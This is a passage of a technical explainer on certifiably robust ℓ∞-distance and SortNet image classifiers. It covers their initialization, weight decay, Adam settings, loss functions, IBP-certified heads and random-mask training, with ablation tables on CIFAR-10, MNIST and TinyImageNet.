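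For each layer with as many outputs as inputs, Zhang and colleagues draw the weights from a standard normal distribution and then set the diagonal weights, which connect input j to output j, to −10. The inputs are small after normalization, so the one large weight makes neuron j output xⱼ + 10, and the mean shift removes the constant. The certificate doesn't depend on the initialization.

The table compares the two starting points on CIFAR-10. It gives ordinary accuracy, with no robustness requirement.

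| Layers | Training accuracy, normal start | Training accuracy, copying start | Test accuracy, normal start | Test accuracy, copying start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.01% | 65.93% | 55.76% | 56.56% |
| 6 | 63.46% | 65.51% | 55.85% | 56.80% |
| 8 | 63.46% | 67.11% | 56.72% | 56.64% |
| 10 | 58.72% | 68.84% | 55.04% | 57.18% |

With the copying initialization, adding layers raises accuracy on the training images instead of lowering it. But going from five to ten layers adds only 0.6 points on the test images, which may be why the main experiments use six.

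### A weight penalty that matches the distance

Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, which amounts to penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of w. This suits a conventional neuron because its output is at most ‖x‖₂ · ‖w‖₂ in size. For a distance neuron without a bias, the corresponding bound is

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖∞ + ‖w‖∞,

so the ℓ2 norm of the weights says little about the scale of the output. Zhang and colleagues penalise the squared ℓp norm instead, with the same p as the neurons have at that point in training. The change to weight i at each step is

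Δwᵢ = −λ · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖ₚ)^(p−2) · wᵢ,

with λ = 0.005. For p = 2 this is ordinary weight decay. As p grows, the penalty comes to act only on the largest weight.

In a neuron with weights −10, 1 and 0.5, both penalties shrink the −10 by about 10λ. Ordinary decay also shrinks the 1 by λ, while the ℓp version at p = 8 shrinks it by only about a millionth of that. This difference may explain why ordinary decay hurts. Most weights in a distance neuron receive almost no gradient from the loss, so little stops ordinary decay from gradually pulling them to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm more generally to a mismatch between the ℓ2 penalty and the ℓ∞ distance. Either form of decay affects only which weights training produces, so the certificate still holds.

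### Settings for Adam

The recipe uses Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient:

step = learning rate · m / (√v + c),

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient can thus move almost as fast as one with a large gradient, which partly offsets the concentration of the gradient as p grows.

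This only works if c is smaller than the gradients. *Boosting* explains that at large p most gradients are close to zero, so a large c dominates the denominator and nearly stops the updates. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, the common default of c = 10⁻⁸ gives a step of 9% of the learning rate, while the recipe's value of 10⁻¹⁰ gives 91%. Values of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹² gave almost identical results.

The other unusual setting is β₂, which controls how far back the average v extends. Because p keeps rising, old gradients were computed for a function that the network no longer computes. The recipe uses β₂ = 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 steps, or about one epoch of CIFAR-10 at 512 images per step. The default of 0.999 averages over about ten times as many steps. *Boosting* calls the default too large, but found that 0.98 and 0.995 lowered certified accuracy by only about half a point.

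### How much each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the parts on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their fully connected network has five hidden layers of 5,120 units and a final layer of ten. They randomly cropped and horizontally flipped the training images.

| Smoothed gradients | Copying start | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
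| No | No | None | 28.21% | 8.42% | 7.02% |
| Yes | No | None | 55.63% | 35.28% | 32.56% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 56.15% | 35.96% | 32.71% |
| Yes | Yes | ℓ2 | 53.64% | 32.12% | 29.01% |
| Yes | Yes | ℓp | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |

Smoothing the gradients accounts for 25.5 of the 26.3 points gained between the first row and the last. Without it, clean accuracy is only 28.21%, so the network fails at ordinary classification as well as robustness.

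The copying start adds 0.15 points and ℓp decay another 0.59, but these differences are small and could be partly chance. *Boosting* trained the same architecture with a different loss, five times per setting, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.37 points where training was stable. The copying start may therefore make no difference to the plain six-layer network, although it added about five points when the network had an ordinary classifier head. The 3.7-point drop from ℓ2 decay is too large to dismiss as chance.

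The experiment has no run without mean-shift normalization, which appears to be part of the network throughout. Zhang and colleagues state that shifting the outputs helps but give no figures. *Boosting* later kept the normalization and the copying initialization but dropped ℓp weight decay, and it still certified more images with a different loss. Weight decay is therefore the easiest part of the recipe to leave out.

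The network still underfits with the full recipe. With the copying initialization, the six-layer network correctly classifies only 65.5% of its training images, even when no margin is required.

### Training time

Training an ℓ∞-distance net requires neither adversarial examples nor bounds on the hidden units, so an epoch takes about as long as it does for a conventional network of the same size. The 2021 paper and Zhang and colleagues (2022) both report CIFAR-10 training times on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. Loss fusion is a variant of CROWN-IBP that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding every class score.

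| Method | Seconds per epoch, 2021 paper | Seconds per epoch, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 43.3 | 45.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 112.4 | 87.2 |

The ℓ∞-distance net is about as fast as IBP and more than four times as fast as standard CROWN-IBP. It needs 121 million operations per image for a forward pass, while the IBP network needs 151 million and has to carry two bounds through every layer. The ℓ∞-distance net still isn't clearly faster than IBP, probably because distance operations run less efficiently on a graphics card than the matrix multiplications in conventional networks.

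At 19.7 seconds per epoch, the 800 epochs take about 4.4 hours on one card. The times per epoch are not enough to tell which method takes the least time overall, because that also depends on how many epochs each one needs.

### Convolutions and other optimizers

The main networks are fully connected, so their design doesn't account for the relationship between neighbouring pixels or the fact that an object may appear anywhere in the image. Convolutional layers account for both by applying the same small set of weights at every position. A distance neuron can do the same by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between each patch of its input and the same learned patch. Each output is still an ℓ∞ distance, so the layer is still 1-Lipschitz.

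Zhang and colleagues tested a convolutional version in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10. It had five convolutional distance layers with 3×3 patches, followed by one fully connected distance layer and a small conventional classifier. At ε = 8/255, it reached 49.17% clean and 34.30% certified accuracy. The fully connected version with the same kind of classifier reached 50.80% and 35.42%, and used 123 million operations per image, compared with 566 million for the convolutional version.

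The result is discouraging but far from conclusive, because the convolutional network used settings chosen for fully connected networks and its last distance layer had only 512 units, a tenth of the usual width. Convolution should also leave a smaller share of weights idle. The five convolutional layers have about 1.6 million weights in total, compared with 105 million in the four middle layers of the fully connected network, so the same number of updates reaches a much larger share of them.

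The follow-up papers did not pursue convolutions. *Boosting* kept the fully connected network and left better architectures and optimizers to future work. Zhang and colleagues (2022) still listed convolutional designs as an open question.

*Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (Enaieh and Fercoq, 2026) keeps the gradient sparse instead of smoothing it, and uses the zeros to save computation. It studies neurons that output the maximum of xⱼ + wⱼ over j. An ℓ∞-distance neuron is closely related, because ‖x − w‖∞ is the maximum of all the terms xⱼ − wⱼ and wⱼ − xⱼ.

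Averaging the loss over many images removes most of the saving from sparse gradients. For a max-plus network with random weights on MNIST, Enaieh and Fercoq found that an average of 4.8% of the gradient's entries were nonzero for a single image, compared with 82% for the loss averaged over the dataset. They therefore minimise the largest loss on any training image. With C classes, the gradient of this objective has at most C nonzero entries per layer. With pairwise maxima stored in a binary tree, updating the maximum of N numbers after one changes takes about log N comparisons instead of N.

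Their initialization also differs from the 2021 recipe, which starts from random weights and copying layers. Each hidden neuron starts as a stored training example, much as in the nearest-neighbour construction for ℓ∞-distance nets. This might also work for training distance nets, since it starts near a solution known to have large margins on the stored examples.

The worst-image objective looks less promising for ℓ∞-distance nets. On CIFAR-10, where the six-layer distance net misclassifies a third of its training images, each step would train on a single image that the network may never fit. Enaieh and Fercoq do not train ℓ∞-distance nets or compute robustness certificates, so whether sparse updates could replace ℓp-relaxation remains untested.

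## Why the hinge loss failed and what replaced it

ℓp-relaxation produced nearly all of the original recipe's accuracy, but it also undermined the recipe's loss function. While p is small, the relaxed network is far from 1-Lipschitz, so an image can have a large margin and still lie very close to the decision boundary. The hinge loss treats such an image as finished. Zhang and colleagues diagnosed the problem in *Boosting*, and their solution was to keep the relaxation and change the loss.

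### A threshold that few images reached

For an image with margin m, the hinge loss is

max(θ − m, 0),

where θ is a threshold fixed before training. The loss falls as the margin grows and is zero once the margin reaches θ. A certificate at ε requires a margin above 2ε, so θ should be larger than that. Zhang and colleagues (2021) chose this loss because their generalization bound calls for large margins on the training images.

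For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the hinge threshold θ was set to 80/255, five times the minimum margin of 16/255 needed for certification. *Boosting* reports that only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above θ. Training for 4,000 epochs instead of 800 left the share below 2.5%. Yet it is possible to certify every training image. Given the class distances that Yang and colleagues measured, the nearest-neighbour net gives each one a margin of at least 54/255, more than three times the minimum.

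When almost every margin is below θ, the maximum in the formula has no effect, and the loss averaged over the training set is approximately

θ − (average margin).

Here θ is just an added constant, so the gradient no longer depends on it. Training then maximises the average margin, whatever ε is.

The average margin does not determine how many images are certified. Suppose two images have margins of 0.15 and 0.10, both above the 0.063 required at ε = 8/255. If an update changes the margins to 0.25 and 0, the average stays the same, but the second image loses its certificate. The hinge loss also stays the same with θ = 80/255, or about 0.31, but it would rise with θ = 0.1.

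### How relaxation inflates the Lipschitz constant

*Boosting* derives how far from 1-Lipschitz the relaxed network can be. For a neuron with d inputs,

|‖x − w‖ₚ − ‖x′ − w‖ₚ| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ d^(1/p) · ‖x − x′‖∞.

The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because the ℓp norm adds up d terms, none larger than the largest entry raised to the power p. A layer of these neurons is therefore d^(1/p)-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and the constants multiply from layer to layer. The six-layer CIFAR-10 network has one layer with 3,072 inputs and five with 5,120, so its Lipschitz constant is at most

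3,072^(1/p) · 5,120^(5/p).

The table gives this bound at several points in the relaxation, along with the margin that would guarantee robustness at ε = 8/255.

| p | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Margin required at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 568 | 36 |
| 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.066 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.063 |

At p = 8, a margin of 80/255 guarantees robustness only up to 0.07/255, less than a tenth of one brightness level. Yet the hinge loss provides no gradient for any image that has reached this margin. As p rises, the network becomes less sensitive to its input and the margins shrink. *Boosting* reports that the share of training images with margins above the hinge threshold θ dropped sharply once p began to rise and did not recover during the relaxation. By that stage the gradients are sparse, which makes it hard to move the weights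 to a better solution.

This also explains the high threshold. With a small θ, most images pass the threshold early, when passing it guarantees almost nothing, so training on them stops too soon. Under the original loss, thresholds of 6ε or less lowered certified accuracy even on the training images. A large θ keeps images in training for longer, but by the end nearly every image is below the threshold and the loss becomes an average. According to the bound, a margin of 80/255 is sufficient for ε = 8/255 only from about p = 32, roughly 285 epochs into the original 800.

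No fixed threshold θ suits the whole schedule, because the required margin falls from 36 to 0.063. One could lower θ in step with the Lipschitz bound, but the ablations in *Boosting* do not include this.

The argument depends on the relaxed network being as sensitive as the bound allows. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took fully trained networks, set p back to 8 without changing the weights, and used a 20-step PGD attack to find the largest change in any class score within 1/255 of each test image. Dividing that change by 1/255 gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

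| Loss used in training | Average over test images | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Original hinge loss | 123.5 | 168.4 |
| Replacement loss | 121.5 | 183.4 |

The largest value is about a third of the theoretical 568, so the bound is loose by a factor of about three at most. The check uses weights from the end of training, which may behave differently from the weights during the p = 8 phase. The two rows are nearly the same, so the replacement loss does not work by making the relaxed network less sensitive.

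On MNIST, the same calculation gives a bound of about 165 at p = 8, yet the original hinge loss still reached 92.64% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. An inflated Lipschitz constant early in training therefore doesn't always prevent high certified accuracy. It does more harm on datasets where few images can regain a large margin later.

### The replacement loss

The new loss for an image x with label y is

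λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min(max(1 − m/θ, 0), 1),

where g(x) is the vector of class scores and m is the margin. CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers:

CE(z, y) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y.

Cross-entropy is most useful early in training. It always falls as the true class's score rises relative to the others, so every image keeps contributing to the loss, however large its margin. This keeps the margins growing even when nobody knows how large they need to be. Cross-entropy also sends a gradient through all K scores, while the hinge loss uses only two.

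The cross-entropy loss multiplies the scores by a learnable number s, called a temperature, to correct their scale. A conventional network can enlarge its scores through its last linear layer, but an ℓ∞-distance net has no operation that multiplies. With two classes and s = 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a cross-entropy of 0.644, only slightly below the 0.693 for a tie. With s = 50, the loss is 0.007. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) points out that, for a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, tuning the temperature is equivalent to tuning the Lipschitz constant. In *Boosting*, s starts at 1 and has a fifth of the usual learning rate. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ranking of the classes, so Zhang and colleagues drop s after training and compute certificates from the original scores.

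The second term is a clipped hinge loss. It equals 1 for any misclassified image, falls linearly to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to θ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The next table compares it with the ordinary hinge loss divided by θ, which puts both on the same scale, for θ = 48/255 and ε = 8/255.

| Margin | Ordinary hinge | Clipped hinge | Certified at 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 2.59 | 1 | No |
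| −0.05 | 1.27 | 1 | No |
| 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.79 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Certified accuracy counts each image as either a success or a failure, and the clipped loss is closer to that count than the ordinary hinge loss is. Images with margins of −0.30 and −0.05 both count as failures, but the ordinary hinge loss is about twice as large for the first.

The clipped loss is flat for negative margins, so it gives no gradient on misclassified images. This does no harm early in training, because cross-entropy still provides a gradient for them. It helps late in training, when p is large and the gradients are sparse. An image that is still misclassified by then is unlikely ever to be certified, and leaving it out lets the remaining updates go to images that the network already classifies correctly and might still certify.

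The coefficient λ controls the change from one term to the other. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, λ stays at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, while p is 8. Over the next 1,150 epochs, it decays exponentially to 0.0005 as p rises to 1,000. For the last 50 epochs, p is infinite and λ is zero, so only the clipped hinge loss remains.

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses a similar combination for ℓ2 networks, but starts from cross-entropy, which on its own does little to widen margins once the loss is small. It then subtracts a multiple of the certified radius for correctly classified images. This reward has no upper limit, while the clipped hinge loss stops at θ. Lai and colleagues later criticised the unlimited reward because its gradient is discontinuous and can dominate training. The clipped hinge loss's gradient also jumps when the margin crosses zero.

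### What the new loss gained

*Boosting* used the same architectures as the 2021 paper and reports the median of eight runs. For values of ε where the 2021 paper had no result, Zhang and colleagues ran its code and tuned θ with a grid search.

| Dataset | ε | Clean, hinge | Clean, new loss | Certified, hinge | Certified, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.66% | 98.93% | 97.70% | 97.95% |
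| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54% | 98.56% | 92.64% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.33% | 60.61% | 50.94% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.80% | 54.30% | 33.30% | 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 55.05% | 48.50% | 19.28% | 29.04% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain grew with ε, from 3.2 points to 6.8 and then 9.8. At 16/255, the share of correctly classified images that also had a certificate rose from 35% to 60%. The networks themselves also became more robust. At 8/255, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose to 41.84%, from the 36.19% that Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured for the original network.

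The clean accuracies are consistent with the hinge loss having stopped depending on its threshold. When ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the tuned threshold rose from 80/255 to 128/255, but clean accuracy under the hinge loss changed by less than two points. Under the new loss, the same doubling lowered clean accuracy by nearly six points, so training traded some correct predictions for greater robustness on others.

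Besides changing the loss, *Boosting* trained for 1,300 epochs instead of 800, raised the initial learning rate from 0.02 to 0.03, and left out weight decay. The longer training explains little of the gain, since 800 epochs with the new loss still gave 39.61% certified accuracy at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues (2022) also tried 3,000 epochs and found certified accuracy no better or even worse, possibly because of overfitting.

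### Which parts of the loss matter

*Boosting* compares five losses on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tuning the settings for each and reporting the median of five runs. The third loss is cross-entropy computed after subtracting a threshold θ from the true class's score.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, θ = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy, s = 1 | 55.58% | 33.23% |
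| Cross-entropy with threshold, θ = 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ fixed at 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ decaying from 0.1 | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Cross-entropy alone does no better than the hinge loss, so removing the early threshold is not enough. One reason may be that cross-entropy is almost linear when s = 1 and margins are a few tenths. Minimizing it then increases the average gap between scores, much as minimizing the degenerate hinge loss does.

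Most of the improvement comes from combining the two terms. It is unclear how much is due to the clipping, because no row pairs cross-entropy with an ordinary hinge loss. *Boosting* emphasizes the early phase of training, when the inflated Lipschitz constant distorts the hinge loss. But ignoring images the network has little chance of classifying correctly in the late phase could also account for a large part of the gain, and these results cannot separate the two effects.

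When λ is fixed, its value determines the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Small values also make training unstable. Over five runs, the standard deviation of clean accuracy is 5 points at λ = 0.005, compared with 0.4 points at λ = 0.02.

| Fixed λ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.0% | 37.7% |
| 0.05 | 56.5% | 38.8% |
| 0.02 | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 38.1% |
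| 0.005 | 47.5% | 37.0% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At λ = 0.1, the network has 2.2 points higher clean accuracy and 4.4 points higher certified accuracy than one trained with the original hinge loss. At λ = 0, accuracy stays at chance level because an untrained network misclassifies most images, and the clipped hinge loss provides no gradient to correct them.

Letting λ decay avoids the instability at small values. The schedule ends at 0.0005, a tenth of the smallest nonzero value in the table, but by then the network has already learned to classify from the cross-entropy loss. The decay adds 0.8 points over the best fixed value, about twice the standard deviation between runs. The exact settings also matter less. All 20 combinations of starting and final λ that Zhang and colleagues tried gave more than 39% certified accuracy, and half gave more than 39.75%.

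The threshold matters more. The next figures are medians of three runs.

| θ | 3ε | 4ε | 5ε | 6ε | 7ε | 8ε | 9ε | 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 35.2% | 38.5% | 39.6% | 40.1% | 39.5% | 39.1% | 38.7% | 38.3% |

Thresholds from 5ε to 8ε work about equally well, but 3ε scores almost five points lower. On the training images, the best threshold is now close to the theoretical minimum of 2ε, whereas under the original loss it was 6ε. The peak certified accuracy on those images is also 10 points higher. Test images still benefit from a threshold of 6ε, presumably because margins tend to be smaller on new images and the higher threshold compensates for this.

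### Poor results with 200 classes

The new loss did badly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a plain ℓ∞-distance net on it for 1,000 epochs at ε = 1/255. They searched over five starting and five final values of λ, and four thresholds from 12/255 to 24/255. The best network reached 12.57% clean and 11.04% certified accuracy. The 2021 paper had reported 16.31% certified accuracy on the same dataset for an ℓ∞-distance net that ended in a small conventional classifier and was trained with a loss based on interval bound propagation.

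The network scores poorly because it classifies too few images correctly, not because the certificates miss many robust ones. Accuracy under PGD was 11.09%, so at most 0.05% of the test images could be robust without having a proof. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that the approach may not suit large datasets with very many classes, but they do not describe a mechanism.

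Clipping may be the cause. If training accuracy is nearly as low as test accuracy, only a small minority of the training images affect the updates in the late phase. Cross-entropy would have to separate the 200 classes before λ becomes negligible, using scores that cannot change quickly.

Other differences from CIFAR-10 could also be responsible. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000, and its ε is half of the smallest one tested on CIFAR-10. *Boosting* notes that ℓ∞-distance nets have less of an advantage when ε is very small. No published result exists for a plain ℓ∞-distance net trained on TinyImageNet with the original hinge loss, so the low accuracy could come from the architecture as much as from the loss. In the same 2022 paper, a SortNet that ended in a conventional classifier did much better with a very similar loss, certifying 17.92% of the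 TinyImageNet test images. The number of classes is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

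## Adding sorted inputs or an ordinary classifier head

The network that did badly on TinyImageNet consisted entirely of ℓ∞-distance neurons. At almost every input, each class score depends on a single entry of the vector passed to the last layer, so that layer cannot add up many small pieces of evidence. In 2021 the same group put a small conventional classifier on top of the distance layers, and in 2022 they replaced the distance neuron with a unit that adds up its sorted inputs.

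### Certifying a conventional head

A plain ℓ∞-distance net is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, including in regions that contain no realistic images. Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered this a stronger constraint than classification requires. They kept the distance layers as a feature extractor g and added a head h with no Lipschitz constraint. In the CIFAR-10 version, g has five layers of 5,120 distance neurons. The head has 512 hidden tanh units and a linear layer with ten outputs, and contains about 2% of the network's 123 million weights.

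Because g is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, shifting every pixel by up to ε shifts every feature by up to ε. The features therefore stay inside a cube around g(x) with the same ε, and it is enough to prove that h predicts the right class throughout that cube. Any certification method for conventional networks can supply this proof. Zhang and colleagues used IBP:

1. Each perturbed feature lies within ε of its original value zᵢ.
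2. A hidden unit with weights w and bias b therefore receives an input within ε·‖w‖₁ of w·z + b.
3. Tanh is an increasing function, so its values at the two ends of this range bound the unit's output.
4. The true class's score minus a wrong class's score is a linear function of the hidden outputs, and the intervals give its smallest possible value. If this is positive for every wrong class, the prediction is robust.

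Bounding the difference between two class scores directly is tighter than bounding each score separately. Suppose a hidden output t lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the true class scores 3t, and another class scores 2t. Bounded separately, the true class can score as low as 1.2 and the other as high as 1.2, which doesn't prove that the true class wins. But the difference is t, which is at least 0.4, so the true class always scores higher.

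Adding the head removes the network's simplest property, that half the margin is a certified radius. The input to a hidden unit with a weight of 0.01 on each of the 5,120 features can change by 51.2ε, so the final margin alone no longer certifies robustness. IBP also determines only whether a prediction is certified at a chosen ε, so finding the largest certified ε requires a search. The search takes little computation because the features do not depend on ε and only the head has to run again. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at a single ε took 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.73 for the plain net.

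Training becomes more complicated too. The plain net needs only its ordinary scores and a margin threshold, while the composite network's loss is

κ · CE(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case scores),

where the worst-case scores come from the IBP bounds. Zhang and colleagues set κ to 0.5 on MNIST and to 0 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so on the two colour datasets the network trained only on worst-case scores. They also trained with a slightly larger perturbation than they tested, such as 8.8/255 for a test at 8/255. They raised it gradually over the first 100 epochs, while p stayed at 8.

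### What the head contributes

Zhang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 ablation at ε = 8/255 with the head in place.

| Smoothed gradients | Copying start | Weight decay in g | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 37.68% | 28.72% | 27.76% |
| Yes | No | None | 37.61% | 30.99% | 29.71% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 48.97% | 36.21% | 35.02% |
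| Yes | Yes | ℓ2 | 45.34% | 33.48% | 32.49% |
| Yes | Yes | ℓp | 50.80% | 37.06% | 35.42% |

When trained without smoothed gradients, the plain net certifies 7.02% of the images and the composite network certifies 27.76%. The head receives dense gradients even when the distance layers receive almost none, so it can probably learn to classify whatever features those nearly untrained layers produce.

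The copying start adds 5.3 points here, compared with 0.15 for the plain net. With this start, the head initially receives the first layer's outputs, which may be easier to classify than the outputs of five random distance layers. The ablation does not test this explanation.

The full composite network has 2.1 percentage points higher certified accuracy than the plain net, but six points lower clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues (2022) found little difference in accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, with 36.51% for the composite network and 36.19% for the plain one. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy fell from 2.9 points to 1.1, which accounts for most of the certified gain.

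The loss may explain this better than the architecture does. The IBP loss targets certification at a specific ε, while the plain net's hinge loss had come to measure the average margin. *Boosting* later replaced the hinge loss and raised the plain net to 40.06% without a head. When Zhang and colleagues (2022) added a head to SortNet and used similar losses for both versions, median certified accuracy rose by 0.25 points at 2/255 and fell by 0.57 points at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the head therefore adds little once the loss is good. It seems more useful on datasets with many classes, where the plain net failed.

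### The SortNet unit

SortNet changes the neuron itself. For an input vector x, a unit outputs

u(x) = wᵀ sort(σ(x + b)), with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1.

Each unit has its own vector b, which adds a separate bias to each input. The unit then applies the activation σ, which can be any 1-Lipschitz function, to each entry, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum of them. This combines the weighted sums of standard Lipschitz networks with the order statistics that those networks cannot approximate.

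To see that the unit is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, suppose that no entry of x changes by more than t. Adding b leaves the changes as they are, and σ cannot enlarge them. Sorting cannot enlarge them either. If the k-th largest entry is v, at least k entries are v or more. After the change, those entries are all at least v − t, so the new k-th largest entry is too. Reversing the roles of the old and new vectors shows that it is at most v + t. The weighted sum therefore changes by at most

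|w₁| · t + … + |w_d| · t ≤ t.

As with distance neurons, this makes every layer and the whole network 1-Lipschitz. The final layer adds an output bias, which does not change the Lipschitz constant.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron with weight vector v is the special case of a SortNet unit with σ(z) = |z|, w = (1, 0, …, 0) and b = −v, so its output is the largest |xⱼ − vⱼ|. A distance neuron also adds a bias to this output, which SortNet can absorb into the next layer's b.

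GroupSort networks are also a special case of SortNet, at least for inputs in a bounded range. The activation becomes the identity, and large offsets keep the groups apart during the full sort. For example, with groups (2, 5) and (7, 1), subtracting 100 from the second group gives (2, 5, −93, −99), which sorts to (5, 2, −93, −99). Adding 100 back to the last two entries gives (5, 2, 7, 1), with each group sorted separately. SortNet can absorb these offsets into later biases, and w serves as a weight row in the GroupSort network.

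SortNet is more flexible than an ℓ∞-distance net or a GroupSort network. With equal weights of 1/d and the identity activation, a SortNet unit computes the exact mean of its inputs, which a distance net can only approximate. Each SortNet unit also has its own sorted order, whereas all the units in a GroupSort layer share the same sorted values. A SortNet unit can therefore use a large bias to move one input to the front, or push an input to the back and give it zero weight, without affecting the other units.

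### Replacing the sort with random masks

That flexibility makes the general version expensive. Each unit sorts a differently shifted copy of the input, so a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs needs 5,120 full sorts for each image. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the weights as a geometric series:

wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

For ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. They add up to 1 − ρ^d, which never exceeds 1. With ρ = 0 and the absolute-value activation, the unit is a distance neuron. Since ρ is fixed before training, the network learns only its biases and has as many parameters as a distance net of the same shape.

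For a vector x with no negative entries, these weights satisfy

wᵀ sort(x) = E[max(s₁x₁, …, s_d x_d)],

where E denotes the average over random masks. Each sᵢ is independently 1 with probability 1 − ρ and 0 with probability ρ. The k-th largest entry sets the maximum when the mask keeps it and drops the k − 1 larger ones. The probability of this is (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), exactly the weight of that entry in the sorted sum. If the mask drops everything, the maximum is zero and adds nothing to the average. The practical SortNet uses the absolute value as σ, so the entries are never negative.

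For x = (3, 1) and ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the sorted sum is 0.5 · 3 + 0.25 · 1 = 1.75. The four masks are equally likely:

| Mask | Masked input | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The average of the maxima is 7/4, or 1.75. Training draws one mask at each step and computes a maximum, with no sorting.

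The equality holds for a single unit with fixed inputs but not for a whole network. Suppose the next layer computes |u − 1.75|, where u is the output of the unit above. The result is zero with the exact sort, but with random masks it is 1.25, 1.25, 0.75 or 1.75, which averages 1.25. Training therefore optimises a noisy version of the final network, much as dropout does.

In practice, SortNet's masking closely resembles dropout. All the units in a layer share the same mask, so masking an input amounts to removing a unit from the layer below, which leaves a smaller ℓ∞-distance net at each step. Ordinary dropout usually rescales the surviving values to preserve their average sum, but SortNet does not rescale them because its geometric weights already account for the masking.

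Zhang and colleagues do not mask the pixels, so the first layer still uses ordinary distance neurons. This avoids a drawback of setting ρ above zero, which is that changing only one input by 1 changes the output of a unit with geometric weights by at most 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.3 in the first layer, no SortNet could certify the OR dataset at a radius above 0.35, although the best possible radius is 0.5. The loss can be very small in later layers, where many units can carry the same signal. Ten copies, for example, have a combined weight of 1 − 0.3¹⁰, which is almost 1.

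Masking also reduces computation, because the network doesn't compute a removed unit's output or use it in the next layer. Between two hidden layers, the computation falls to (1 − ρ)² of the original amount, or 49% for ρ = 0.3. Graphics cards run fastest when they apply the same instructions to many images, so each group of 32 images shares a mask, and a batch of 512 uses 16 masks.

SortNet takes 14.0 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.9 for the plain net in *Boosting*. But SortNet trains for 3,000 epochs instead of 1,300, so training takes about 11.7 hours instead of 6.8.

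A masked maximum still has a sparse gradient, so SortNet keeps ℓp-relaxation with the same range of p. It also keeps mean-shift normalization, but Zhang and colleagues compute the means after training, in one pass over the training set, because means computed from the randomly thinned networks would be wrong. They omit the copying initialization and apply no weight decay to the SortNet layers.

### Computing the certificate at test time

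At test time, each SortNet unit sums its ten largest values using the geometric weights, without random masks, so the same image always produces the same scores. For a SortNet without a head, the certified radius is again half the margin.

Dropping the remaining values changes a unit's output by at most ρ¹⁰ times its largest value, or about 0.000006 of that value for ρ = 0.3. The certificate holds whatever the size of this error, because setting weights to zero only reduces ‖w‖₁ and so keeps the network 1-Lipschitz. The proof holds exactly for the ten-value network, as long as that network also makes the predictions.

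Finding ten values takes longer than finding one, so certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes 8.00 seconds, compared with 1.73 for the plain net. This is still less than a millisecond per image.

### How much the sorted inputs help

To measure the effect of ρ, Zhang and colleagues trained SortNet on CIFAR-10 with values of ρ from 0 to 0.5, keeping the rest of the training the same and running each setting eight times. They tested it with and without a head, at both 2/255 and 8/255. In all four cases, an intermediate value, usually ρ = 0.3, gave the best certified accuracy, often more than five points above the result for ρ = 0.

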